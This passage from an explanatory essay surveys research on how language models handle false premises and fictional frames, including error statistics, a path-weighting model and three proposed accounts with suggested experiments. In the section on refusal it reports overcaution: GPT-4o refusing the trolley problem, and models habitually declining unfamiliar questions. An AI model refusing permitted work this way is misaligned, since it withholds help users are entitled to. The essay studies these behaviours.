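| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 2.50% | 3.15% | 78.08% | 80.43% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.76% | 10.26% | 57.56% | 53.00% |

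The last two columns are shares of each model's errors. With little reasoning, for instance, Claude got both facts right for 76.34% of the questions but still chose the wrong scientist on 18.99% of those, and these mistakes make up 60.66% of its errors. Questions where a model got both facts wrong account for at most 5.5% of its errors. Errors in neither group came from questions where the model got only one of the two facts right.

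When the prompt included profiles of both scientists, six of the eight combinations of model and reasoning setting produced no errors at all, and the worst produced 3.38%. The models could therefore compare two people and apply the decisive fact. They mainly had trouble recalling the right fact while making the comparison. More reasoning helped Claude and DeepSeek a great deal, GPT-5.2 slightly and Gemini not at all. (Gemini also helped to write the questions, so its low error rates aren't comparable with the others.)

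One could still argue that the models lack an ability. A separate question about Einstein and relativity puts the name and the fact side by side, which makes the fact much easier to recall, and a lucky guess would count as knowledge. Handling false premises includes recalling facts without that help, as in the Eiffel Tower question, where the premise never mentions the tower.

Hu and colleagues' second set is closer to a premise stated in the prompt. It consists of 500 everyday choices in which a detail rules out the usual answer. In the paper's example of the problem, someone wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models suggest walking, which leaves the car at home. DeepSeek without reasoning got 36.4% of the 500 questions wrong, Claude 16.2%, GPT 8.8% and Gemini 3.6%. Some of the answers are debatable. In one question, a stagehand has to tell the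 projection operator where a spare cable is during a live show. The keyed answer is to send a chat message rather than walk over, but a careful person might choose either.

The paper explains both kinds of error with a model in which a prompt activates several paths, each leading from a cue to a task. The probability of an answer is a weighted sum over the paths:

P(answer | prompt) = sum over paths of P(path | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, path).

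Suppose training text links short distances with walking nine times as often as it links car washes with driving. If the rest of the prompt doesn't change this ratio, the walking path gets a probability of 0.9 and the model's answer is to walk. If the words "car wash" favour driving by 20 to 1, the odds become 20 to 9 in favour of driving, a probability of about 0.69.

The main theorem assumes that the prompt doesn't change the relative weights of the two paths, though an extension lets it shift them by a limited amount. Under the main assumption, it follows almost immediately that the more common path prevails, so the theorem describes only how such errors could arise. Hu and colleagues could not inspect the companies' training data to count how often anything occurs. They did check whether models prefer famous names, and found the reverse. The wrong scientist was the more famous one in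 61.3% of the questions, and every model had a lower error rate on those than on the rest. They suggest that narrower associations matter, such as the one between a scientist and a prize, but did not measure them.

### Refusal as a learned habit

Companies also train assistants to refuse certain requests, and a refusal can hide an ability as effectively as a confusing format can. GPT-4o's refusals to answer the trolley problem were performance failures of this kind.

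In *Shared Imagination*, by contrast, a refusal was often the best available reply, so the same habit of refusing can be mistaken for an ability to recognize fiction. Claude 3 Opus answered only 44% of the questions written directly but 87% of those based on a paragraph. Perhaps it noticed the fiction less often in the second kind. But a model that habitually declines unfamiliar technical questions would also refuse many questions about invented concepts, without judging any of them fictional. Asking about real but obscure concepts would distinguish the two explanations, since a model that can recognize fiction should refuse those questions less often than questions about invented concepts.

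Refusal training may change how a model handles hypotheticals, as well as whether it answers them. Finetuning Qwen3-8B to believe tagged claims had a similar side effect, changing how the model represented other statements in its instructions. Researchers could test one model before and after refusal training using Hu and Frank's method of comparing the probabilities of two answers, which gives the model no opportunity to refuse. If the preference for the in-frame answer stays the same, the training has changed only what the model writes.

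### Three accounts of what a model does with a frame

A model that has the ability could use it in different ways. On one account, it follows surface cues, so the word "vegetarians" makes "cabbages" more likely without anything in the model corresponding to a supposition.

Another account is that the model *conditions on context*. It uses the whole prompt to infer what kind of text this is and what should come next, but has no separate marker for "fiction". On this account, an alternate history of Venice is just a text in which 1870 is a likely date. Hu and colleagues' weighted paths are a mathematical version of this idea, in which the prompt is evidence about which task the model faces.

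On the third account, the model tracks a speaker or role and keeps that speaker's claims apart from others. In 2023, Shanahan and others described chatbots in terms of role-play. In 2026, Marks and others wrote about *persona selection*, the idea that training picks out one character, the helpful assistant, from the many a model has learned to imitate. On this view, the model leaves a story by returning to the assistant's voice.

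| Account | In-frame answers | After the frame ends | Training on labelled fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface cues | Correct only when the words of the premise suggest the right answer | "In reality" has little effect while the cue words are still in view | The model learns the story's associations, and the label is one more phrase |
| Conditioning on context | Correct when the context outweighs stored knowledge | Leaks grow with the length of the story and shrink with a stronger exit signal | The label matters only if it helps to predict other training text |
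| Tracking a speaker | Correct even for consequences that the premise doesn't mention | A clear change of speaker restores factual answers, even after a long story | A claim stays with the character who made it |

The cat experiments support the first account for GPT-2 and several models of its time. That account doesn't easily explain how newer models can follow an instruction to use or ignore the same sentence, since the cue words in that sentence don't change. Counting the instruction as another cue would make the account hardly different from saying that models condition on context.

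The training results fit the second account well. Disclaimers on synthetic documents mostly failed, while questions and examples whose answers depended on a document's status taught the model to treat the document differently. The third account can explain why instructions to pretend worked in chats, where the model had a role to play. It explains the document results less well, because a document has an author but no role for the assistant to play and then leave. Its supporters could argue that the model took the documents' authors for reliable narrators, but they would then have to explain why it ignored an author who called the document fake.

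The best evidence for the third account comes from role-play. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the probe's readings swung back and forth with each turn. When Llama played Darwin, it usually gave up his false beliefs after a mild challenge but stayed in character. A model that conditions on context could also produce both results, because the speakers' names and the challenge are part of the context.

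A conversation with two characters would distinguish the accounts better. Suppose Marco says the Venetian republic ended in 1870, Lucia says 1820, and Marco talks fifty times as much. The user asks each of them for the date, then asks the assistant for the real one. If the model keeps speakers apart, Marco's extra talk shouldn't matter. If it only weighs the context, 1870 should start to appear in Lucia's and the assistant's answers as Marco's share of the text grows. If it follows surface cues, it should answer 1870 for nearly every speaker.

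A very good context model might still pass, since it could learn that names predict dates. Researchers would then have to look for a marker inside the model. They could find a direction in its activations that separates characters' claims from the assistant's in one set of stories, then change the activations along that direction in a new story. If this replaced all of Marco's false claims with true ones at once, including claims on subjects absent from the first set, the natural explanation would be a shared marker for his role. If each claim needed its own adjustment, the model would more likely be using the context to handle each claim separately.
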